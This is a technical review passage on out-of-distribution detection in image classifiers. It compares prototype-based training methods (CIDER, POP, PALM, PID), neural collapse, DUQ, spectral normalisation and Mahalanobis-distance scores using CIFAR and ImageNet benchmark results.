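Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on house numbers, textures and three sets of scene photos (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). The average FPR95 was 83.1% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network, 67.2% for SSD+, 60.2% for KNN+ and 46.9% for CIDER. The improvement was large at the time but uneven. KNN+ and CIDER use the same score, so the next table compares only their training.

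| Unfamiliar images | KNN+: FPR95 | CIDER: FPR95 | KNN+: AUROC | CIDER: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.2% | 23.1% | 0.928 | 0.952 |
| Places365 | 80.7% | 79.6% | 0.776 | 0.734 |
| LSUN | 49.0% | 16.2% | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| iSUN | 75.0% | 71.7% | 0.827 | 0.830 |
| Textures | 57.2% | 43.9% | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| Average | 60.2% | 46.9% | 0.861 | 0.877 |

The average AUROC rose by only 1.5 points, and LSUN accounts for half of the reduction in FPR95. On Places365, FPR95 hardly changed and the AUROC fell slightly below that of the softmax probability (0.742). The headline figure is also somewhat optimistic, because $\alpha = 0.5$ did best on these same five test sets.

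Training mattered more than the choice of score. When Mahalanobis distance replaced its default nearest-neighbour score, CIDER's average FPR95 was 44.4%, slightly better than with the default and far better than the 67.2% SSD+ got using Mahalanobis distance.

Ming and colleagues also trained with each loss alone:

| Loss | AUROC, Places365 | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, average of five | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
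|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 0.796 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 75.2% |
| Dispersion only | 0.548 | 0.698 | 0.541 | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.734 | 0.963 | 0.877 | 75.4% |

Dispersion alone fails because no term ties an image to its own prototype. Adding dispersion to compactness raises the average by 2 points, which Ming and colleagues take as evidence that dispersion is key to detection, but the whole gain comes from LSUN. Over the other four datasets, the average falls from 0.857 to 0.855 because a 6-point loss on Places365 offsets gains on house numbers and textures.

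The CIFAR-10 results are another reason for caution, because CIDER's separability is 42% higher than that of SSD+ but its average FPR95 is only slightly lower (about 13% versus 14.6%). Results from more than one method are needed to determine whether tighter and better-spread classes help in general.

### Fixed directions and a place for the unknown

If the goal is to spread prototypes apart, one can compute the best arrangement before training. Zou et al. (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first place the prototypes as far apart as possible and then train the features to align with them, which avoids the poor arrangements that training can get stuck in. They report a 5.37% reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, the ideal angle between any two prototypes is only 90.6°.

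Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, also fix the prototypes, but they keep similar classes close together. Their method, POP, additionally reserves some directions for the unknown. It sets up the final layer before training:

1. Take a tree of class labels in which, for example, cat and dog both sit under "animal". The distance $d_{ij}$ between two classes is the height of the lowest branch that contains both.
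2. Add a few imaginary outlier classes, each at the same distance from all real classes and farther away than any two real classes are from each other.
3. Turn distances into similarities with $s_{ij} = 1/(d_{ij}+1)$, and find unit vectors whose cosines equal these similarities.

For CIFAR-10, the largest distance between real classes is 3, which gives a cosine of 0.25 and an angle of 75.5°. The best version had two outlier directions at distance 4, or 78.5° from everything else. No training image has an outlier label, so the outlier directions affect training only through the softmax denominator, where they penalise known images whose features point toward them. The loss also adds a larger penalty when the network confuses classes that are far apart in the tree.

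In an illustration with two features and three CIFAR-10 classes, an ordinary network was about 60% confident at the point where the three classes meet. Adding one outlier direction at the centre of the three prototypes reduced the confidence there to about 30%.

POP does not use a distance for scoring. With the sign turned so that a high score means unfamiliar, it multiplies the length of the unscaled feature vector by the largest cosine:

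$$s_{\text{POP}}(x) = -\|u\|\max_k\cos(w_k,u) = -\max_k w_k\cdot u$$

The weight vectors $w_k$ have length 1, so this is the maximum logit. It depends on the length of the feature vector, which training ignored.

On CIFAR-100, POP had an average FPR95 of 47.8%, against 54.1% for the next-best method. This figure is not comparable with CIDER's 46.9%, because POP's test used a smaller network and a different set of unfamiliar images, including CIFAR-10 photos. Removing the outlier directions raised POP's FPR95 to 53.3%, and replacing its loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised it to 52.1%. With both changes, it was 54.6%, so the two parts work much better together than either does alone.

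The most informative comparison replaces the tree's prototypes with random ones at right angles to one another. Although these are more widely spread, the FPR95 rose to 63.1% and the AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.744, so a wider spread is not always better. This result fits Miller and colleagues' concern that equally spaced anchors would keep a network from learning which classes are alike.

### When one prototype is not enough

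CIDER and POP give each class a single direction, which suits a class whose images all look alike. But if half the images of a class point at 0° and the other half at 80°, the prototype is their mean direction, 40°. Every training image is then 40° from the prototype, while an unfamiliar image exactly between the two groups is 0° from it. With a prototype for each group, every training image is 0° from its nearest prototype and the unfamiliar image is 40° from both.

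Training can try to merge the two groups, but it may not succeed. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some CIFAR-100 images were almost at right angles to their prototype in a network trained with CIDER. Their method, PALM, gives every class six prototypes and shares each image out among them:

1. Within each class, compute the cosine between every image in the batch and every prototype, and turn the cosines into weights $w_{i,m}$ that are larger for closer prototypes. A balancing procedure gives all six prototypes the same total weight, which stops one of them from taking every image.
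2. Set the smallest of each image's six weights to zero, so that a prototype far from an image has no effect on it.
3. Move each prototype toward the weighted sum of its images and scale it back to length 1. The old position keeps a weight of 0.999, so the prototypes move far more slowly than CIDER's.
4. Update the network with a version of the compactness loss in which each class contributes a weighted sum over its prototypes:

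$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_m w^{y_i}_{i,m}\,e^{p^{y_i}_m\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_k\sum_m w^{k}_{i,m}\,e^{p^{k}_m\cdot z_i/\tau}}$$

Here $p^k_m$ is the $m$-th prototype of class $k$. A second term pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, which keeps each class's six prototypes from spreading apart as if they were separate classes.

With the same network and five test sets as CIDER, PALM had an average FPR95 of 28.0% and an AUROC of 0.938. CIDER's average FPR95 was much higher, at 46.9% in its own paper and 40.9% as listed by Lu and colleagues. On Places365, where CIDER had not improved, PALM's AUROC was 0.847. On CIFAR-10, PALM's FPR95 was 15.0%, slightly worse than CIDER's 13.0%.

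PALM scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance, using the features before the projection head. Its six prototypes lie in the 128-dimensional space after the head, so the score doesn't use them. Their benefit must therefore come from how they shape the features. PALM still reached 30.2% with the nearest-neighbour score.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that any finite number of prototypes misses some of the variation within a class. They replace the list with a continuous distribution, as if each class had infinitely many prototypes. The loss then involves averages over all of them, which would normally require drawing many random samples. Gaussian distributions avoid this, because the average of an exponential has an exact formula. For a prototype $p$ with mean $m$ and covariance $S$,

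$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{p\cdot z/\tau}\right] = \exp\left(\frac{m\cdot z}{\tau} + \frac{z^\top S z}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The second term is larger when $z$ points along a direction in which the prototypes vary a lot. With this kind of average, an unusual example therefore counts as less unfamiliar if it is unusual in a way that is common for its class. Peng and colleagues report state-of-the-art results in several settings.

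### Choosing the number for each class

PALM gives every class the same number of prototypes, so the apple class gets as many as a class with much more varied images. Two methods from 2026 let the number differ between classes.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose the number of prototypes for each class once, before training. Their method, APEX, runs the training images through DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. It then models each class as a mixture of Gaussians, tries different numbers of components, and chooses the number with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion. More components fit the images better, but the criterion penalizes the extra parameters. Training then proceeds much as in PALM.

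The number of prototypes is varied because spare ones can end up in the wrong place. When Peng and colleagues retrained PALM, about 9% of its prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another class, as with leopard and tiger or rose and tulip. With adaptive numbers, none did, and the average FPR95 fell from 33.4% to 30.1%. It fell further, to 29.3%, when they also divided the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a factor that is larger for classes with tight, well-separated prototypes.

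Whether this improves on PALM depends on the baseline, since the original PALM paper reports 28.0%. Another test weakens the case for matching numbers to classes. When Peng and colleagues assigned the same set of numbers to classes at random, the FPR95 was 30.8%, only 0.7 points worse than with the correct assignment. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

The other method, PID, changes the number during training. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, describe two phases of 50 passes through the data:

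1. In the first phase, PID splits a prototype in two if the images around it vary more than twice as much as is average for that class. The split follows the direction in which they vary most.
2. In the second, it compares each prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class with its distance to the nearest one of its own class. If the first is less than 2.5 times the second, PID removes the prototype, because it lies too close to a class boundary.

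On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, or fewer than two per class on average. PID's average FPR95 was 25.3% and its AUROC was 0.939, the best of the methods tested on this network. Achieving this with so few remaining prototypes is evidence against the idea that classes need many of them, although the larger number may have helped earlier in training.

The result is also sensitive to the splitting threshold. Changing it from 2.0 times the average to 1.9 or 2.1 raises FPR95 to 36.7% or 38.6%, both worse than PALM. Finding the right value requires testing on unfamiliar images, which a user may not have.

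These averages come mostly from far-OOD images. The next table compares them with results on CIFAR-10 photos, a harder near-OOD test, using figures from the CIDER, PALM, APEX and PID papers.

| Method | Prototypes per class in training | Average FPR95, five datasets | Average AUROC, five datasets | AUROC, CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | – | 83.1% | 0.753 | 0.763 |
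| SSD+ | None | 67.2% | 0.859 | 0.737 |
| KNN+ | None | 60.2% | 0.861 | 0.759 |
| CIDER | 1 | 46.9% | 0.877 | 0.733 |
| PALM | 6 | 28.0% | 0.938 | 0.723 |
| APEX | Varies, set before training | 29.3% | 0.929 | – |
| PID | Varies, changes in training | 25.3% | 0.939 | 0.677 |

On CIFAR-10 photos, none of the listed spherical methods beats the softmax probability of an ordinary network. PID performs worst there, although it is the best method on the other five datasets. This pattern does not hold for every near-OOD test. On resized ImageNet photos, PID had an FPR95 of 19.3%, compared with 27.0% for PALM and 56.9% for CIDER.

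## Does tighter clustering make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect?

PALM and PID both train networks to form tight clusters, but on CIFAR-10 photos both were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the softmax probability of an ordinary network. Whether tight clusters help depends on how the training affects unfamiliar inputs, which are not in the training data.

### More empty space, or less information

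The argument for tight clusters is based on open-space risk. If the known classes take up less space, the accepted balls around their prototypes can be smaller, so an unfamiliar input is less likely to fall inside one and be mistaken for a familiar input. Measurements on Class Anchor Clustering fit this argument, since its loss reduced the overlap between the distances of known and unknown inputs.

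Training that tightens the clusters of known classes also moves unfamiliar inputs, because the same network computes the features of both. The argument assumes that the unfamiliar inputs stay where they are. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe a danger they call feature collapse, in which the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, so no score computed from those features can distinguish the two.

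Their example has two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which normally lie within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. If the network drops $x_2$ before the final features, the inputs $(1, 1000)$ and $(1, 0)$ have identical final features. That would be a serious failure if $x_2$ were a medical measurement, but correct if it were the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them which one applies. A loss that pulls each class toward a single point also favors dropping $x_2$, because any feature that varies with $x_2$ keeps examples of the same class apart.

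### Neural collapse

Classifiers tend to form tight clusters even without a special loss if training continues long after they have stopped making errors on the training data. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 as neural collapse. It has four measurable parts, usually numbered NC1 to NC4:

1. The features of each class shrink toward the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall mean $\bar\mu$, the class means become equally long and spread out as far as possible. The cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(K-1)$.
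3. The weight vector $w_k$ of each class comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_k - \bar\mu$.
4. The classifier's choice becomes the class with the nearest mean.

All four properties of neural collapse describe inputs from the known classes, and none determines where the network maps an unfamiliar input in feature space. Neural collapse therefore does not imply feature collapse, despite the similar names.

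Measures of tightness can also disagree. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compare the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions in which the class means do not differ. A lower value means stronger collapse. For the earlier example, with prototypes at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ and a variance of 1 in both directions, the value is 0.125, and it does not change if the variance along the second feature rises to 100. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) instead divides the total variance within classes by the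 total variance of all the features. With the same change in variance, this ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.96. A network can look tightly collapsed by the first measure while its classes remain spread out in directions that do not affect the logits.

### An experiment that varies the collapse

Harun and colleagues built networks in which one layer stays loose and a later one is tight. The first part, the encoder, is a standard image network. An extra loss term pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, after scaling to length 1:

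$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\min_{j\neq i}\|\tilde z_i-\tilde z_j\|$$

The second part, the projector, has two layers whose weights stay frozen in the symmetric pattern of neural collapse. Its output, scaled to length 1, goes to the classifier.

The researchers trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used eight other datasets to test detection and generalisation. For detection, they measured how often the energy score classified images from these datasets as familiar. For generalisation, they trained a small classifier on each layer's features to recognise the classes in these datasets, and measured its error.

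| Network and layer | NC1 | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the layer with tighter clusters is better for detecting unfamiliar inputs and worse for learning new classes. One would expect the second result if collapse discards differences that aren't needed to tell the known classes apart.

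The two layers also differ in depth, so the table alone does not prove that collapse causes the better detection. More controlled comparisons change only the VGG17's projector. Freezing its weights instead of training them lowered NC1 from 0.50 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%. Scaling its output to length 1 lowered NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%.

Other results from the same experiments show that the degree of collapse does not by itself predict how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1, 0.38, but its FPR95 was 87.4%. The method raised the transformer's NC1 from 2.47 in an ordinary network to 2.75, but still cut its FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2%.

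The term that spreads out the encoder's features even helped detection in the projector, where FPR95 was 65.1% with it and 67.5% without it. Perhaps a network does best if it preserves differences between inputs for as long as possible and compresses them only at the end. But the baselines, an ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18, were very weak, with FPR95s of 94.9% and 97.4%, when a random score would get 95%. Harun and colleagues also tested only the energy score, so a distance score might not gain as much.

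### Scores built on the collapsed geometry

If a network has partly collapsed, a detector can look for unfamiliar inputs that do not fit the pattern. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the alignment between class means and weight vectors, which lets the weight vectors serve as prototypes. With the sign turned so that a high score means unfamiliar, and with $y$ as the predicted class, their NCI score is

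$$s_{\text{NCI}}(x) = -\|w_y\|\cos(w_y,\,z-\bar\mu) - \alpha\|z\|_1$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute feature values, a measure of the feature vector's length. Liu and Qin argue that the features of familiar inputs must lie far from the origin to form the spread-out pattern, while nothing in training pushes those of unfamiliar inputs outward.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the average AUROC was 0.905 with or without the length term. On an ImageNet network with looser clusters, the term raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.886, and adding it to the k-nearest-neighbour score raised that score's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.864. Neither network had fully collapsed. After 50 passes through the data, another CIFAR-10 network's features for familiar inputs were already closer in angle to the weight vectors than its features for house numbers were.

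Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, report a further regularity. As training went on, the average feature vector of an unfamiliar dataset became nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Their score measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions along which the training features vary most. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions,

$$s_{\text{NECO}}(x) = -\frac{\|Pz\|}{\|z\|}$$

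If we keep only the horizontal direction in the two-class example, this ratio equals the one in fDBD, so NECO also detects $(2,10)$ but misses $(10,0)$.

For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. On an ImageNet transformer, this gave an average FPR95 of 27.5%, compared with 33.1% for the maximum logit alone. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO detected house numbers better than the softmax score did (AUROC 0.886 versus 0.773), but it detected CIFAR-10 photos less well (0.703 versus 0.754). The average feature vector of unfamiliar inputs can be perpendicular to the class means even when individual inputs are not, and photos that resemble the known classes probably share many of those classes' directions in feature space.

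### DUQ: distances with a penalty against collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues wanted tight clusters without feature collapse. Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), replaces the softmax layer with a centroid $e_k$ for each class and a kernel that falls from 1 toward 0 with distance:

$$K_k(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{\|W_k z-e_k\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right], \qquad s_{\text{DUQ}}(x) = 1-\max_k K_k(x)$$

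Here $n$ is the number of entries in a centroid, and $W_k$ is a matrix that the network learns for each class, so that the distance can leave out different features for different classes. The constant $\sigma$ was 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With this value, the kernel is 0.61 if entries typically differ by 0.1, and 0.01 if they typically differ by 0.3.

The loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

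$$L = -\log K_y - \sum_{k\neq y}\log(1-K_k)$$

The first term equals $\|W_y z-e_y\|^2/(2n\sigma^2)$, a direct penalty on the squared distance to the correct centroid. The remaining terms in DUQ matter only near a wrong centroid, so an outlying example is still pulled at full strength toward its own centroid, whereas the softmax in prototypical networks can cancel this pull. The kernel values also need not add up to 1, so an input can be far from every class. Each centroid is a moving average of its class's transformed features, with a weight of 0.99 to 0.999 on the old value.

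To keep different inputs apart, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\left[\left\|\nabla_x\sum_k K_k(x)\right\|^2-1\right]^2$$

The gradient measures how quickly the sum of the kernel values changes when the pixels change. The penalty is high if the sum changes too quickly, which would harm generalisation, or hardly at all, which would suggest collapse. A one-sided penalty that only limits rapid change is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same output satisfies it. On a toy problem with two crescents of points, the network was confident only near the data when trained with the two-sided penalty. With the one-sided penalty or none, it was also confident far from the data.

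The next table shows results for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs.

| Network | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.906 | 94.1% |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.861 | 94.2% |
| DUQ with penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.927 | 93.2% |

Without the penalty, a loss that pulls every class toward its centroid led to worse detection than ordinary softmax training. Feature collapse would produce this result, although the two networks also use different scores. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by how well the score detected the classifier's own mistakes on CIFAR-10, without using house numbers. An ensemble of five softmax networks scored 0.933, slightly better than DUQ, but took about four times as long to run.

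The distance loss alone worked well on an easier pair of datasets, with photos of clothing as familiar inputs and handwritten digits as unfamiliar ones. DUQ reached 0.948 without the penalty, compared with 0.843 for softmax. The best penalty strength raised this only to 0.955, and a strong penalty lowered it to 0.934. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because its classes are more varied, so the network has to discard more information to bring each class together.

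They call their explanation of the penalty speculative. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but the sum of kernel values is a single number, and its gradient picks out only one direction. Small changes in the 3,071 perpendicular directions leave the sum unchanged, however large the penalty, so the network could still merge inputs that differ in those directions.

The penalty also raises the time for one pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and switched to spectral normalisation.

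### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, by dividing the layer's weights by the most they can stretch any vector. The goal is to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

$$a\,\|x-x'\| \le \|z(x)-z(x')\| \le b\,\|x-x'\|$$

The upper bound keeps the features smooth. The lower bound, with $a > 0$, rules out both feature collapse and complete neural collapse, since two different photos of dogs cannot have identical features.

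Limiting the stretch generally gives only the upper bound. The lower bound relies on residual layers, which add their output $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, the layer cannot shrink a distance to less than $1-c$ times its original size. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth: with $c = 0.9$, ten layers could still shrink a distance to one ten-billionth of its original size. The bound also depends only on the distance between inputs, so two photos of the same dog get the same guarantee as photos of a dog and a fox that differ equally in their pixels.

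Two methods use this constraint. SNGP (2020) combines it with an output layer that is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether such output layers are necessary. Their method, DDU, trains a softmax network with spectral normalisation and residual layers, then fits one Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance, to the features of each class. An input's score is its negative log density under the mixture of these Gaussians. The table gives AUROCs for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

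| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did about as well as the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the regularised features, but SNGP has the same kind of constraint and did no better than softmax on house-number images. DDU's lead on those images must therefore come partly from the Gaussian density.

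Jimenez and Katzfuss found that a network may not need the constraint. They leave a trained classifier as it is and look for a layer that has not yet collapsed. Among the layers where variance within classes is more than 20% of the total, they choose the one where labelling inputs by the nearest class mean is most accurate. They then fit a model such as DDU's Gaussians to that layer. Their detector matched or beat methods that require retraining. With it, VGG16, which has no residual layers, did as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation. In these networks, the information missing from the final features was still present a few layers earlier.

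*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cites a related warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices. Another response, in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), is to replace DUQ's penalty with a network that satisfies both bounds by construction. This guarantees that the constraint holds, but it remains unclear whether pixel distance is the right thing to preserve.

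### Where unfamiliar inputs land

Ming and colleagues expected unfamiliar inputs to lie between the known classes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found instead that they gather around one common point. The researchers estimate this point, $F^*$, by averaging the features of images made of random noise. An input near it counts as unfamiliar, so in the convention used for prototypes the score is

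$$s(x) = -\|z-F^*\|$$

Their explanation starts before training, when a network with random weights maps nearly all inputs close to one point. Each training step then changes the weights so as to move the training examples. How far another input moves depends on how similarly its features respond to the same changes in the weights:

$$\frac{dz(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta(x,x_m)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z(x_m)}$$

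The factor $\Theta(x,x_m)$ measures the similarity between the input $x$ and the training example $x_m$. An input unlike anything in the training data hardly moves from the starting point.

This account predicts a gradual transition, and Huang and colleagues saw one in a network trained on faces. Images without faces lay nearest to $F^*$, poor photos of faces farther out, and clear ones farthest. Near-OOD inputs may therefore also lie far from $F^*$, though not as far as the known classes. Huang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on nearly all their benchmarks, with a lead of about 5 points of AUROC on two large face datasets. But they combined several layers and tuned the weights on 1,000 images from each pair of datasets, as Lee and colleagues had done.

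How much tighter clusters help depends on where unfamiliar inputs land in feature space. Suppose ten class means are spread as far apart as possible, each at distance 1 from the centre. An unfamiliar input at the centre is 1 away from every prototype, and one midway between two prototypes is 0.75 away from both. Once the threshold for accepting 95% of familiar inputs falls below 0.75, the detector rejects both inputs, and further tightening doesn't help detect either. The remaining errors come from unfamiliar inputs that land closer to a prototype. DUQ's kernel values suggest there can be many of these. Most CIFAR-10 images had values near 1, but the values for house numbers were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1.

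### Corrected and spoiled pairs

Because AUROC compares pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the effect of moving features can be stated exactly. Wang and Xiao call a pair corrected if a change in the scores turns the wrong order into the right one, and spoiled if it does the reverse. If no two scores are equal,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{after}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{before}} = \Pr(\text{corrected}) - \Pr(\text{spoiled})$$

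Suppose that some change brings all six of these invented inputs closer to their nearest prototype:

| Input | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 7 | 1 |
| Familiar B | 14 | 10 |
| Familiar C | 16 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar X | 12 | 11 |
| Unfamiliar Y | 17 | 14 |
| Unfamiliar Z | 18 | 13 |

Before the change, seven of the nine pairs are in the right order. The change corrects one pair, B and X, but reverses two, C with Y and C with Z, so AUROC falls from 7/9 to 6/9. This happens even though the familiar inputs move closer by 3.7 on average and the unfamiliar ones by only 3. Most of the familiar inputs' movement comes from A, which was already ranked correctly against every unfamiliar input. The same can happen with a new training loss, so a smaller average distance within the known classes does not guarantee better detection.

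Wang and Xiao tested this on trained networks by moving each feature vector toward stored training examples of the class it already resembled most. Their score was the highest similarity to any class along the path, so the movement could only make an input look more familiar. They chose the rule and the number of steps on one part of the ImageNet validation data, then kept both fixed.

| Data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
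|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out validation data | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| 200-class ImageNet | 0.881 | 0.875 |

The movement improved detection on ImageNet but worsened it on all three other datasets, and spoiled pairs outnumbered corrected ones in all nine runs. In one CIFAR-10 run, it corrected 0.57% of pairs and spoiled 2.17%. Inputs switching to a different class cannot explain the loss, because Wang and Xiao checked 20,205 paths on these three datasets and found no switches. However, a version that pulled features toward several classes at once improved AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though it reduced AUROC on ImageNet from 0.718 to 0.660.

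When features move only slightly, a familiar and an unfamiliar input can change order only if their scores are nearly equal. In a separate test, Wang and Xiao pushed features slightly *away* from their nearest class mean and looked at the 5% of pairs with the closest scores. In 14 of 15 runs, AUROC rose when the unfamiliar inputs in these pairs lost more similarity and fell when the familiar ones did. The average over all pairs suggested an improvement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet, but AUROC fell very slightly on each.

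## Why does the same distance work on one model and fail on another?

Mahalanobis distance can detect unfamiliar inputs poorly even on a network that classifies very well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two transformers trained to classify ImageNet images, a SwinV2 with 87.1% accuracy and a ViT with 84.5%. On NINCO, a set of near-OOD photos screened to exclude ImageNet objects, the distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with the SwinV2 and 31.3% with the ViT. Both detectors used the same formula and the same training images, so the difference must come from how the two networks arrange their features.

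### What the formula assumes

The usual Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. A detector can make mistakes if either assumption is false.

Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart and vary along a single feature, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. A distance threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is 4.9 units from each class mean. It rejects 10% of class B and almost none of class A. It also accepts an unfamiliar input that is 4.8 standard deviations from the mean of class A.

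Heavy tails, meaning more extreme examples than a Gaussian would produce, cause a similar problem. For a Gaussian class with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 1.96 units from the mean. If a tenth of the examples have a standard deviation of 5 instead, the threshold rises to 3.4 units, which leaves much more room for unfamiliar inputs to fall within it.

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that the method's assumption of a shared covariance is implausible. The classes of a softmax classifier tend to stretch outward from the origin in different directions, so no single covariance fits them all. Their plot of a digit classifier with two features shows this pattern. The method was nevertheless the state of the art when they wrote.

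### Do class prototypes matter?

Their explanation is that the score owes little to the classes. In their house-number test, the distance to the overall mean $\bar\mu$ had worked just as well as the distance to the nearest class mean. With $\Sigma_0$ as the covariance of all the training features, its square is

$$M_0(z) = (z-\bar\mu)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\bar\mu)$$

They call this the marginal Mahalanobis distance. They also used it in Lee and colleagues' full method, which includes input perturbation and several layers, and tested 18 combinations of network, familiar data and unfamiliar data. When they tuned each detector on the same kind of unfamiliar images as in the test, the marginal and class-wise versions differed by at most 0.8 points of AUROC.

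The class-wise and marginal versions differed far more when the unfamiliar test images were of a different kind from those used for tuning, but neither was reliably better. After tuning on house numbers, the class-wise version detected scenes better with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.984 against 0.930). With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the marginal version detected TinyImageNet photos much better (0.851 against 0.584).

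If the distance relies mostly on information that the classifier doesn't use, adding an output-based score should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added one such score, ODIN, and detection improved in most of these transfer tests. The marginal version's AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from 0.741 to 0.863 with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, but fell from 0.851 to 0.700 with the ResNet.

Nearly all of these tests used unfamiliar images that look very different from the familiar ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tried the marginal distance on a harder pair, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The marginal distance had an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than chance, while the distance to the nearest class mean reached 0.749. So prototypes do matter when unfamiliar inputs resemble the known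 classes.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

An AUROC of 0.749 is still worse than the 0.801 of the softmax probability on the same network. To find out why, Ren and colleagues split the distance into contributions from separate directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance within classes along direction $i$, and $l_i$ is the input's deviation from the class mean in that direction, then

$$M_k(z) = \sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

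The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups had similar distances along the remaining directions, which therefore added a large amount to every score without helping to separate the groups. Kamoi and Kobayashi saw the reverse with house numbers, where the directions with little variance provided nearly all the separation.

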